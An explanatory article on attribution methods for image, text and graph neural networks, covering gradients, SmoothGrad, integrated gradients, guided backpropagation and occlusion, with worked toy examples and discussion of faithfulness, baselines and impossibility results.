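# Explaining image, text and graph networks with gradients, occlusion and hidden features

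## Image, text and graph networks, and what it means to explain a prediction

Attribution methods explain one prediction of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input contributed. The parts may be the pixels of an image, the words of a sentence, or the atoms and bonds of a molecule represented as a graph. Some of the best-known methods take the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Others cover part of the input and record how the output changes, or project the values inside the network back onto the input. Researchers developed these techniques on image classifiers, adapted them to text, and in 2019 extended them to graph neural networks, which make predictions about molecules, citation networks and other data made of linked objects. How well the techniques work on graphs depends on what each kind of network computes.

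### What a trained classifier computes

A trained classifier is a fixed function from numbers to numbers. The image network in Zeiler and Fergus (2013), *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour planes, or 150,528 numbers, and passes it through eight layers. The first layer slides 96 small learned filters over the picture and records how strongly each patch matches each filter, which produces a stack of grids called feature maps. A function called ReLU then sets every negative value to zero, and the next layer repeats the process on the new grids. All the values between input and output are called hidden features.

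The network computes a score for each class, called the class score. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. Attribution usually starts from the class score instead of the probability. The probability of "dog" can rise merely because the score of "cat" has fallen, so explaining the probability means partly explaining the other classes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman gave this reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), where they used class scores to search for images that a network would assign strongly to a class.

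Training also uses gradients, but it keeps the picture fixed and changes the weights. An algorithm called backpropagation computes how the error would change with each weight, and the training procedure adjusts the weights slightly in response. To explain a prediction, one holds the weights fixed and runs the same algorithm one step further, down to the input. For each input value, this gives the rate at which the class score would rise if that value rose slightly.

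For a linear model with score S = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight vector w, and a large weight marks an input that matters. A deep network is not linear, but Simonyan and colleagues point out that a linear function approximates it near any particular image x₀, with the gradient at x₀ as its weights. The approximation holds only near x₀. Suppose a score equals x up to x = 1 and stays flat above that. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, yet setting x to 0 would lower the score by 1. In *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023) similarly object that gradients on graphs measure sensitivity, which is not quite the same as importance.

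### Pixels, tokens and graphs

An image classifier takes a fixed-size grid of pixel values that can vary almost smoothly. If one pixel gets a little brighter, the result is still an image.

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). A token can't be changed by a small amount, so the model's output has no gradient with respect to it. But the network converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and these can vary continuously, so we can take gradients with respect to them. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes the usual form of explanation, a single importance score per token, which can be computed from these gradients or by deleting, masking or replacing tokens. The gradient has one entry for every number in the embedding, so the gradient approach also requires choosing how to combine these entries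 into one score.

A graph is represented by two tables. The node-feature matrix X has one row per node, for example the type of each atom. The adjacency matrix A has a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. Graphs differ in size, their nodes differ in how many neighbours they have, and the order of the rows is arbitrary. *Understanding Convolutions on Graphs* (Daigavane, Ravindran and Aggarwal, 2021) contrasts this arbitrary order with images, where a pixel's absolute position identifies it. A four-node graph can have up to 24 numberings, and a sensible network must give the same answer for all of them.

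*A Gentle Introduction to Graph Neural Networks* (Sanchez-Lengeling, Reif and colleagues, 2021) represents images and sentences as graphs too. Each interior pixel becomes a node with eight neighbours, and each word points to the next. Every image of a given size has the same adjacency matrix A, so A carries no information about the particular image and its role doesn't need explaining. In a molecule or a social network, the edges are part of the evidence, so an explanation may have to score entries of A as well as entries of the node feature matrix X.

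### Two graph convolution layers on four nodes

Most graph neural networks (GNNs) work by message passing, a framework that Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017) set out in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*. In each layer every node collects a message from each of its neighbours, adds the messages up, and uses the sum to update its own features. A widely used version is the graph convolution layer of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*:

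H′ = ReLU(Â H W)

Here H holds the current features of all nodes, one row each, and starts out as X. The learned weight matrix W mixes the features within a node and is the same for every node. To get Â, Kipf and Welling start with the adjacency matrix and add a 1 for each node's connection to itself, so that the node keeps its own features. Then they divide the entry for nodes i and j by √(dᵢdⱼ), where dᵢ is the number of i's neighbours plus one. This makes the scale of the values more even between nodes with many and few neighbours, and keeps the values from exploding or vanishing over many layers.

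Take four nodes in a chain, a–b–c–d, with one feature each, and let every weight be 1. The end nodes have d = 2 and the middle nodes d = 3. So an end node keeps 1/2 of its own value, a middle node keeps 1/3 of its own and receives 1/3 of the other middle node's, and the two outer edges carry 1/√6, or about 0.408. Now put a 1 on node c and 0 everywhere else:

| | a | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
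| Input | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.408 |
| After layer 2 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.389 | 0.340 |

After one layer node a still has nothing, because c is not its neighbour. But b has picked up part of c's signal, and in the second layer b passes some of it on: 0.408 × 0.333 = 0.136. The signal has travelled along a walk, a sequence of edges, from c through b to a. For arbitrary non-negative features the value at a after two layers is

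0.417·x_a + 0.340·x_b + 0.136·x_c

and x_d does not appear. The coefficient of x_a is itself the sum of two walks, one that stays at a throughout (0.250) and one that goes to b and comes back (0.167). A third layer would bring in d. In general, as Kipf and Welling note, k layers reach the nodes up to k steps away.

The features of d have no effect on a, but the edge between c and d does, because the scaling depends on how many neighbours c has. Deleting that edge raises the coefficient of x_c from 0.136 to 0.167.

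### Classifying nodes and classifying graphs

Kipf and Welling used two such layers to classify the nodes of a single large graph. In Cora, one of their datasets, the nodes are 2,708 documents, the edges are 5,429 citation links, and each document has 1,433 features that record which words it contains. The whole model fits on a line:

Z = softmax(Â ReLU(Â X W₀) W₁)

Each row of Z holds one document's probabilities over seven subject classes. Training used the features of all the documents but the labels of only 20 per class. Predicting a class for each document is node classification, which Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues compare to labelling each pixel of an image or tagging each word of a sentence with its part of speech.

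Graph classification gives one answer for a whole graph, such as whether a molecule smells pungent. It resembles classifying an image or deciding whether a review is favourable. The network needs a further step, the readout, which merges the final features of all the nodes in a way that does not depend on their order, for instance by summing or averaging them. Gilmer and colleagues used this design to predict 13 properties of each of about 134,000 small organic molecules. These properties were physical quantities rather than classes, but a network that classifies molecules would differ only in its last step.

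Which parts of a graph an explanation must consider depends on whether the GNN classifies a node or the whole graph. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019) observe in *GNNExplainer* that a node's computation graph, the surrounding part of the graph used to compute its final features, fully determines the node's prediction, so an explanation only needs to consider that part. With Kipf and Welling's layer, the scaling factors have to be counted as part of the computation graph. An edge can be essential for one node's label and irrelevant to another's, so a single set of edge scores can't explain the predictions for all nodes. When the GNN classifies the whole graph, every node feeds into the readout, so any node may need a score.

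### Three questions about a prediction

People who want to explain a prediction have mostly asked how sensitive the output is to a part of the input, how the output changes when that part is removed, or where in the input a hidden feature comes from. The chain of four nodes is small enough that we can answer all three questions by hand. Every node has the feature 1, and we treat the value at node a after two layers, 0.893, as the class score.

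The gradient measures sensitivity, and here it consists of the coefficients already given: 0.417 for a, 0.340 for b, 0.136 for c and 0 for d. By this measure, node c matters a little.

To ask what happens without c, one must first decide how to remove it. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over their pictures to find out whether the classifier was locating the object or relying on the background. The grey square is a baseline, a neutral input that stands for missing information. On the chain, the nearest equivalent is to set c's feature to 0, which lowers the score from 0.893 to 0.757. Cutting the edge between b and c instead leaves a and b connected only to each other, which changes the scaling and raises the score to 1.000. So whether c supported the prediction or held it back depends on how one removes it. The example uses nothing unusual, but it is a toy with made-up weights and doesn't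 show how often the problem arises in trained networks.

Zeiler and Fergus studied hidden features by asking which pattern of pixels had caused a given activation deep in the network. The question looks easier in a GNN because each node keeps its own row from the first layer to the last. However, a node's final features can come from other nodes' inputs, so reading them as the node's own calls for some caution. In the table above, node b ended with 0.222 although its own input was zero; all of it came from c.

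In the survey *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2020) argued that these three families of methods do not transfer directly to graphs, mainly because edges are discrete and structure is important. They also described gradient and hidden-feature methods as easy to extend to graphs, so the first claim has to be tested for each method.

### One prediction or the whole model

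All this concerns single predictions. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define an attribution as a list of numbers, one per input feature, that divides up the credit for one output. Simonyan and colleagues both explained single predictions and described the model in general. Their saliency maps show the gradient for one photograph. They also generated artificial images that maximise a class score, which show what the network has learned about the class and don't correspond to any photograph. Yuan and colleagues call the two kinds of explanation instance-level and model-level, and warn that a pattern generated for a whole class may not exist in the real world. Ying and colleagues take an intermediate approach, combining the explanations of many nodes of one class into a prototype.

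### Faithful to the model, or plausible to people

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties of explanations that earlier work had often failed to distinguish. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, and the paper illustrates the danger with a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in this situation, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

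Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that asking people whether an explanation looks good cannot test its faithfulness. If people knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users do better is not enough either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights were unrelated to the model's computation. They also object to scoring explanations against human annotations of what the model should have used, because an explanation of a mistaken prediction should show the mistake.

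The remaining option is to test the model itself, commonly by erasing the parts of the input that the explanation ranks highest and checking whether the prediction changes. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume the parts contribute independently, an assumption they report without endorsing. It seems especially doubtful for graphs. Ying and colleagues describe an edge that matters only when another path exists to close a cycle, so neither the edge nor the path has a separate contribution to measure.

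Perfect faithfulness is probably impossible, since an explanation simplifies the model and so must lose something. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. Six years later, Sun lists the design of reliable tests among the open problems and treats usefulness to the user as a third property. The methods also often contradict each other. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They trace many such disagreements to choices built into each method, such as the baseline, and doubt that it usually makes sense to ask which explanation is correct before those choices are stated.

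## Gradients on ImageNet classifiers

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs. Networks trained for its annual competition became the standard test bed for gradient explanations. Simonyan and colleagues trained a convolutional network on the 2013 competition data, which had 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. On 17.7% of the validation images, the correct class was not among the network's five highest scores. They wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the score of one class.

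The ranking uses the linear approximation from the previous section, whose weights are w = ∂S/∂I, the gradient of the class score at that photograph. Where an entry of w is large, a small change to the pixel changes the score a lot, and Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, so w has three entries per pixel, and they used the largest absolute value as the pixel's saliency. If a pixel's derivatives are 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue, its saliency is 0.7. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. For their published pictures, they averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of the photograph.

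Taking absolute values discards whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. This seems worthwhile on ImageNet, where Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that absolute values gave clearer pictures. They suggest this is because a ball matters equally whether it is dark on a bright background, which gives a negative gradient, or white on a dark background, which gives a positive one. The sign is worth keeping for handwritten digits that are always white.

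### Locating objects with a saliency map

Simonyan and colleagues tested whether saliency maps could locate objects, using a network trained only on class labels, without boxes or outlines. A saliency map may highlight only the most distinctive part of an object, such as an animal's head, so they used colour to find the rest. They took the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency as a sample of the object's colours and the 30% with the lowest as a sample of the background's, and fitted a colour model to each. A segmentation algorithm called GraphCut then labelled every pixel as object or background. They took the largest connected region of object pixels as the object and drew a box around it.

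They entered this procedure in the 2013 localisation competition, drawing one box for each of the network's top five classes. It failed on 46.4% of the test images, compared with 29.9% for the winner and 50.0% for their own entry from the year before, both of which were fully supervised.

So the gradient carries information about where the object is. The error figure measures this only roughly, because it also depends on the colour segmentation and the classifier's mistakes. Finding the object is also a different task from explaining the prediction. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a faithful map would highlight the water and do badly in this competition.

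### An image that maximises a class score

Their second technique uses the same gradient to make a new image. It searches for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where the second term penalises large pixel values and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The search starts from an image of zeros. At each step it computes the gradient of this expression and moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises it, while the network's weights stay fixed. The resulting pictures show several aspects of a class at once. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, point out that the method needs strong penalties of this kind before people can recognise anything in the result. Later researchers added a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, which gave more natural pictures.

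All this relies on changing pixels by small amounts. An edge in a graph is either present or absent, so it can't change by a small amount, and finding a typical graph for a class requires a different search method.

### Saturation and noise

There are two main reasons to distrust a raw gradient. One is saturation. The function in the previous section that rises with x up to 1 and then stays flat is a small neural network with one ReLU:

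f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) uses as its main example a function that rises from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1 but has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. The gradient therefore gives x no credit for the rise. In an image classifier, this could happen to a feature that the network detects so strongly that small changes in it no longer affect the output.

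The other reason is that raw saliency maps are noisy, with isolated bright pixels that look random. Smilkov and colleagues considered that the network might really rely on scattered pixels, but proposed instead that the derivatives fluctuate at scales too small to matter. To illustrate, they added a tiny amount of random noise to one photograph, moved gradually from the original to the noisy copy, and tracked the derivatives for a single pixel. The derivatives changed substantially along the way, even though the two photographs look identical to a person and the network classified every image in between correctly. This is one pixel in one photograph, but it fits what we know about ReLU networks, which are made of many linear pieces. Nothing in ordinary training makes the slopes of neighbouring pieces similar.

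### Gradient times input, and SmoothGrad

The simplest fix is to multiply each derivative by the value of the input. In a linear model with score w·x, the product wᵢxᵢ is exactly what input i adds to the score, whereas wᵢ is only the rate at which the score changes with xᵢ. The products also make sharper pictures, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph, since an edge between black and white in the input can produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. A worse problem arises if black is coded as 0, because a black pixel then always scores 0. If a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball still never appears in the map.

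Multiplying by the input doesn't help with saturation either. In the example, 2 × 0 is still 0.

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, deals with the noise. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes a saliency map for every copy and averages the maps:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σ M(x + noise), with noise drawn from N(0, σ²)

They found that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and that using more than about 50 copies made little visible difference. They inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye and judged the maps consistently more coherent than those of the plain gradient or of integrated gradients. In the terms of the previous section, these judgements are evidence that the maps are plausible, but little evidence of whether they are faithful.

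Sarpong and Commey explain more exactly what the average measures. If the derivatives keep their signs, SmoothGrad computes the gradient of a smoothed model, whose output is the original model's output averaged over nearby inputs. The average is no longer the gradient of any such model if one first takes absolute values, as Simonyan's maps do.

Blurring helps with saturation only if the noise reaches the sloping part of the function. In the example, if x ranges from 0 to 2 and the noise is 20% of that range, then σ = 0.4. A noisy copy of x = 2 falls below 1 about 0.6% of the time, so SmoothGrad returns 0.006. Recovering the missing credit requires looking at inputs much further away.

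### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues start from the observation that people assign credit by comparison. To say that a cause mattered is to imagine what would have happened without it. They therefore pick a baseline x′ that stands for absence, draw a straight line from the baseline to the input x, and add up the gradients along the line. The attribution of feature i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

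where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With images and a black baseline, this means gradually brightening the picture from black and averaging the gradient over all the stages. Then one multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel and black.

For f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) with x = 2 and x′ = 0, the line from x′ to x passes through the points 2α. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the line, where 2α is below 1, and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 1/2, and multiplying it by (2 − 0) gives 1, the whole change in the output.

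In practice, a sum over a finite number of points replaces the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 calls to the network, and Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, note that the sum can introduce an approximation error. Gradient times input is the crudest case. Sarpong and Commey observe that it is integrated gradients with a zero baseline and a single step, evaluated at the input.

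Sundararajan and colleagues chose this formula because of the axioms it satisfies. They had considered judging methods by experiment, for example by altering the highest-ranked pixels and measuring the drop in the score. But altered pictures can be unlike anything in the training data, so the score might drop because the picture is strange rather than because the pixels were important. They could not find an experiment that distinguished the effect of strange pictures from that of a badly behaved model or a bad attribution method.

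The plain gradient violates the sensitivity axiom, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. It satisfies implementation invariance, which requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions, however their layers are arranged.

Completeness, which requires the attributions to add up to F(x) − F(x′), is stronger than sensitivity. Integrated gradients satisfies it because each feature i moves at the constant speed xᵢ − x′ᵢ as α increases, and so changes the output at the rate (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ. Adding these rates over all features gives the output's total rate of change, and integrating that from α = 0 to 1 gives F(x) − F(x′). Completeness implies sensitivity because if only one feature differs from the baseline, that feature must receive the whole change. As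 *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) puts it, completeness gives the size and sign of an attribution a meaning. For example, an attribution of 0.3 means that the feature contributes 0.3 to the output.

Any smooth path from x′ to x gives completeness, so Sundararajan and colleagues add further axioms to single out the straight line. A feature that never affects the output must get zero attribution. Attributions must also be linear, so that the attributions for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of each model's attributions. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) suggests ensembles of voting models as a case where linearity is desirable. An earlier theorem from the economics of cost sharing shows that only path-based methods satisfy these two axioms along with completeness and implementation invariance.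 Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal attributions to two features that play identical roles in the function and have equal values.

However, integrated gradients is no longer the only method that satisfies the axioms if one may average over several paths. Take F = min(x₁, x₂), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). On the straight line between them, x₁ is always smaller, so integrated gradients gives it the full credit of 1. The Shapley value, from game theory, switches the features on one at a time and averages over both orders. Whichever feature comes second raises the output from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The axioms narrow the choice a lot, but it still depends partly on what one wants the credit to mean.

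### The choice of baseline

The credit each feature gets depends on the baseline, even for simple functions. With a baseline of 1.5 instead of 0, x gets no credit in the saturated function above, since f(1.5) and f(2) are both 1. Sarpong and Commey use the function x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. From (1, 0), the first feature gets 0 and the second gets 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. Both results are correct, but each is relative to a different baseline.

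For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose score is close to zero, and they use a black picture. But the factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) is zero wherever the photograph is also black, so the black ball still receives no attribution. Sarpong and Commey list several alternatives. One is the average of all ImageNet pictures, which is a uniform grey, but then pixels of that grey receive no attribution. Another is a blurred copy of the photograph. A third is to average the attributions over many baselines drawn from the training images, which takes more computation. Sarpong and Commey also point out that the straight line from the baseline to the photograph may pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where the network's gradients may be unreliable.

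Integrated gradients solves the saturation problem, but it requires choosing a baseline image, which the plain gradient doesn't. I don't see a way around this, because a pixel's contribution is defined only relative to what would have been there instead.

### Guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass, not the input. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced it in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) for a network made only of convolutions. They had first tried Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network, which projects hidden features back onto the image, but it gave no recognisable structure for the higher layers.

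The plain gradient, the deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation differ mainly in what they do at a ReLU. On the way forward, a ReLU receives a number and passes it on only if it is positive. On the way back, a signal arrives from the layer above:

- The plain gradient lets the signal through if the forward input was positive.
- The deconvolutional network lets it through if the signal itself is positive, and ignores the forward input.
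- Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive.

| Forward input | Signal from above | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation discards negative signals at every layer. These signals belong to neurons that lower the score under study, so only chains of positive influence remain, and the pictures are much sharper. Grün and colleagues also found that it produced the sharpest pictures among the backward methods they compared.

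Springenberg and colleagues acknowledge that the result is not a true gradient. The function from the saturation example, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), equals x − ReLU(x − 1) for every x, and at x = 0.5 the plain gradient is 1 for both forms. In the first form, the minus sign makes the signal that reaches the ReLU from above −1, so guided backpropagation discards it and returns 0. In the second form, x also reaches the output directly, without passing through a ReLU, so guided backpropagation returns 1. Guided backpropagation therefore violates implementation invariance, because its result depends on how the function is written.

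Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation often failed on pictures with a uniform background. When a picture contained objects of two classes, the method's maps for the two classes differed less than those of any other method they compared, and they could not explain why. Later tests that randomised the network's weights suggested that much of the sharp detail in the maps may come from the photograph.

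### Gradient maps on image networks in 2026

Researchers still use gradient methods as standard baselines. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) proposes a new attribution method and compares it with more than a dozen others on two convolutional networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, and one vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which splits an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. The 565 test images come from 50 ImageNet classes and have pixel-accurate object outlines.

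One measure is the share of total absolute attribution that falls on the object. Another is a flipping test, which replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the picture's average colour and tracks the class score over the first 20% of replacements. A lower score is better because it means the network relied on the pixels the map ranked highest. The table includes layer-wise relevance propagation, a rival method that divides the class score among the neurons of each layer in turn, in proportion to their contributions. The version here gives extra weight to positive contributions.

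| Method | On object: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Flipping: VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain gradient | 0.522 | 0.481 | 0.411 | 10.96 | 5.91 | 8.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 9.24 | 5.17 | 7.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.550 | 0.510 | 0.458 | 11.89 | 5.83 | 7.93 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.601 | 0.711 | 0.644 | 10.07 | 4.53 | 6.64 |
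| The paper's own method | 0.685 | 0.719 | 0.711 | 9.64 | 4.70 | 7.48 |

SmoothGrad beats the plain gradient in every column. In the worst case, adding slight noise to the pictures changed SmoothGrad's maps about half as much as the plain gradient's. SmoothGrad is slower, taking 1.12 seconds per image on the transformer compared with 0.02 for the plain gradient.

Integrated gradients performs less well than its axioms might suggest. It puts more attribution on the object than the plain gradient does, but in the flipping test it is barely better on two networks and worse on VGG-16. The test's design may partly explain this. The attributions compare the image with a black baseline, while the test replaces pixels with an average colour. The test also ranks pixels by absolute value, so pixels that integrated gradients marks as evidence against the class are among the first replaced, which should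 raise the score.

I would also be careful with the object measure, because a map that spread its attribution evenly over the picture would score whatever fraction the object covers. A value near 0.5 is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large the objects are. The settings in the table are also the ones that localised best on a small validation set. *Playing the Network Backward* stresses that agreement with outlines is not faithfulness, and its own method does worse than relevance propagation in the flipping test on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. Still, the plain gradient comes last or second to last in every column, which seems like decent evidence that it is a weak choice for image networks and no better on the vision transformer.

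### What attributions can't establish

Some limits of attribution methods are mathematical, so better methods may not be enough. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, any method that is both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients or the Shapley-based method SHAP, can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. The result covers common uses of attributions: describing a model's behaviour near an input, detecting reliance on spurious features, and advising people what to change to get a different decision.

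An example with one feature illustrates the theorem, though it is much simpler. Suppose the output is 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 2. Completeness then fixes the attribution at 1. The function might be the saturated one, which is flat at x = 2, or x/2, which is rising there. It might also be 2x − 3·ReLU(x − 1) (for x above 0), which rises to 2 at x = 1 and is falling at x = 2. All three get an attribution of 1, so we can't tell from the attribution whether a slightly larger x would raise the output.

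This theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. The gradient gives the correct answer to that question in all three cases, but it can't account for the difference in output between x = 2 and x = 0. Completeness was introduced to fix this, but complete scores lose the local information that the gradient provides, so neither kind of score can replace the other.

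*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof of a different limit. When features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Here "complete" means that the ranking puts the features in a definite order, not that the attributions add up. The proof requires only that there are equally good models that rely on different features. If two features are nearly identical, one training run may produce a model that uses the first, and another run a model that uses the second. The ranking must then change between runs to be faithful to each model. Declaring a tie avoids this but leaves the ranking incomplete.

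The theorem should apply to images, because neighbouring pixels are often nearly copies of each other. But I think it matters less here, because this section is about explaining one trained network, and such an explanation doesn't need to hold for other networks. The theorem becomes a problem when people read a saliency map as a fact about the world, for example that a certain patch of a scan indicates a disease.

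Sarpong and Commey respond to results like these with a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions built into each method. This would help readers see which question a map answers, but it doesn't help those who have a different question. Bilodeau and colleagues instead suggest first deciding concretely what one wants to know, then running the model repeatedly on inputs chosen to find out. They report that this simple approach can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods.

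## Covering parts of an image to see what the classifier needs

A gradient describes how a class score responds to very small changes in a photograph. Covering part of the photograph is a larger change, and it tests more directly whether the classifier needs that part. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the photograph and ran their network once for each position, recording the most probable label and the probability of the correct class. Low values in the resulting map of correct-class probabilities mark the places the classifier depends on.

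In the first of three published examples, a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" drops sharply when the square covers the dog's face, and if the ball is still visible the top label becomes "tennis ball". In the second, a photograph of a car, the classifier is most sensitive to the wheel. The third photograph contains several objects, and covering the dog lowers the probability most, although the most strongly activated feature map responds to faces.

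Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the network locates the object and doesn't just rely on the background. Their three photographs show that it can do this, but are too few to show how often it does. They also recorded probabilities instead of class scores, so the Pomeranian's probability may have dropped partly because the ball's score rose.

Making the map takes one forward pass per position of the square. On a picture 224 pixels wide, a square 32 pixels wide that moves 8 pixels at a time has (224 − 32)/8 + 1 = 25 positions in each direction, or 625 in total. Moving it one pixel at a time takes 37,249 passes. A saliency map takes only one forward and one backward pass, but computing it requires access to the network's internals, while covering parts of the image requires only the output.

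### Redundant evidence

Suppose a classifier computes max(a, b), where a and b are two parts of a picture, each worth 1 when present and 0 when removed. Compare it with min(a, b), which needs both parts:

| Removed | max(a, b) | min(a, b) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| a only | 1 | 0 |
| b only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If we remove one part at a time, max(a, b) never changes, so neither part gets any credit. With min(a, b), each part gets the full credit of 1, and the credits add up to twice the actual drop.

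*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows this redundancy in a real network, using a photograph of several seals. The smallest region that is enough for a confident classification contains part of one seal's face, with whiskers, and still gives more than 90% confidence. The smallest region whose removal prevents a confident classification is much larger, because it has to include the evidence of every seal. A sliding square that covers one seal leaves the others visible, so the map may show no seal as important.

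A larger square doesn't help if the seals are far apart. Trying every pair of the 625 positions would take 195,000 passes, and trying every larger combination quickly becomes impossible. *Reinforcement Explanation Learning* (2021) counts 2^(H×W) ways to hide or keep the pixels of an H by W picture.

Hiding random combinations of parts takes less computation. LIME, a widely used explanation method, divides a picture into regions of similar pixels, hides random subsets of them, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from which regions are visible. It typically uses 1,000 altered pictures, according to *Inpainting Insights* (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026). For max(a, b), if we weight the four rows of the table equally, the average output is 1 with a present and 1/2 without it, so a gets a score of 1/2. By symmetry b gets the same score, so both parts now get credit.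 But min(a, b) gives the same scores, so we can't tell from them whether either part is enough or both are necessary.

### The choice of filling

A convolutional network applies its filters to a complete grid of numbers, so the covered region has to be filled with something. Common choices are grey, black, random noise and a blurred copy of the picture, and each can itself affect the output. Dabkowski and Gal give the example of a green patch, which may count as evidence for grass and so raise the score of "giraffe". *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) points out that black pixels can count as an extra object.

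Blur looks more natural but removes less information. *Hide and Seek* (2026) notes that a blurred region usually keeps its average colour. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) measured how much evidence remained after filling in parts of birds. For the vision transformer ViT-B, 30.3% remained with blur, compared with 9.6% with an average colour and 8.7% with noise.

The most thorough evidence comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), who tested the convolutional network ResNet-50 on 10,000 ImageNet photographs with patches of 16 by 16 pixels blacked out, in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. The network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", probably because a pattern of black squares resembles them. The predictions changed quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant patches first. Once they had hidden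 a quarter of the picture, the predictions were largely unrelated to it.

They also computed LIME explanations using eight different colours to fill the hidden regions. The top regions for any two colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. Blacking out LIME's top regions changed ResNet-50's predictions about as fast as blacking out the top regions of random explanations. Retraining the network on pictures with missing patches largely solved the problem, but retraining produces a different network.

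Even for a linear model, the filling can change which feature seems more important. Suppose the score is 3x₁ + x₂, with x₁ = 0.1 and x₂ = 1. Setting x₁ to 0 lowers the score by 0.3 and setting x₂ to 0 lowers it by 1, so x₂ seems more important. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the score by 1.5 on average for x₁ and by 0.5 for x₂, so x₁ seems more important. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that, for linear models, gradient times input is optimal when the filling is zero and the plain gradient is optimal when it is uniform noise. They also compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 by deleting the highest-ranked pixels, and found that the order of the methods depended heavily on the filling.

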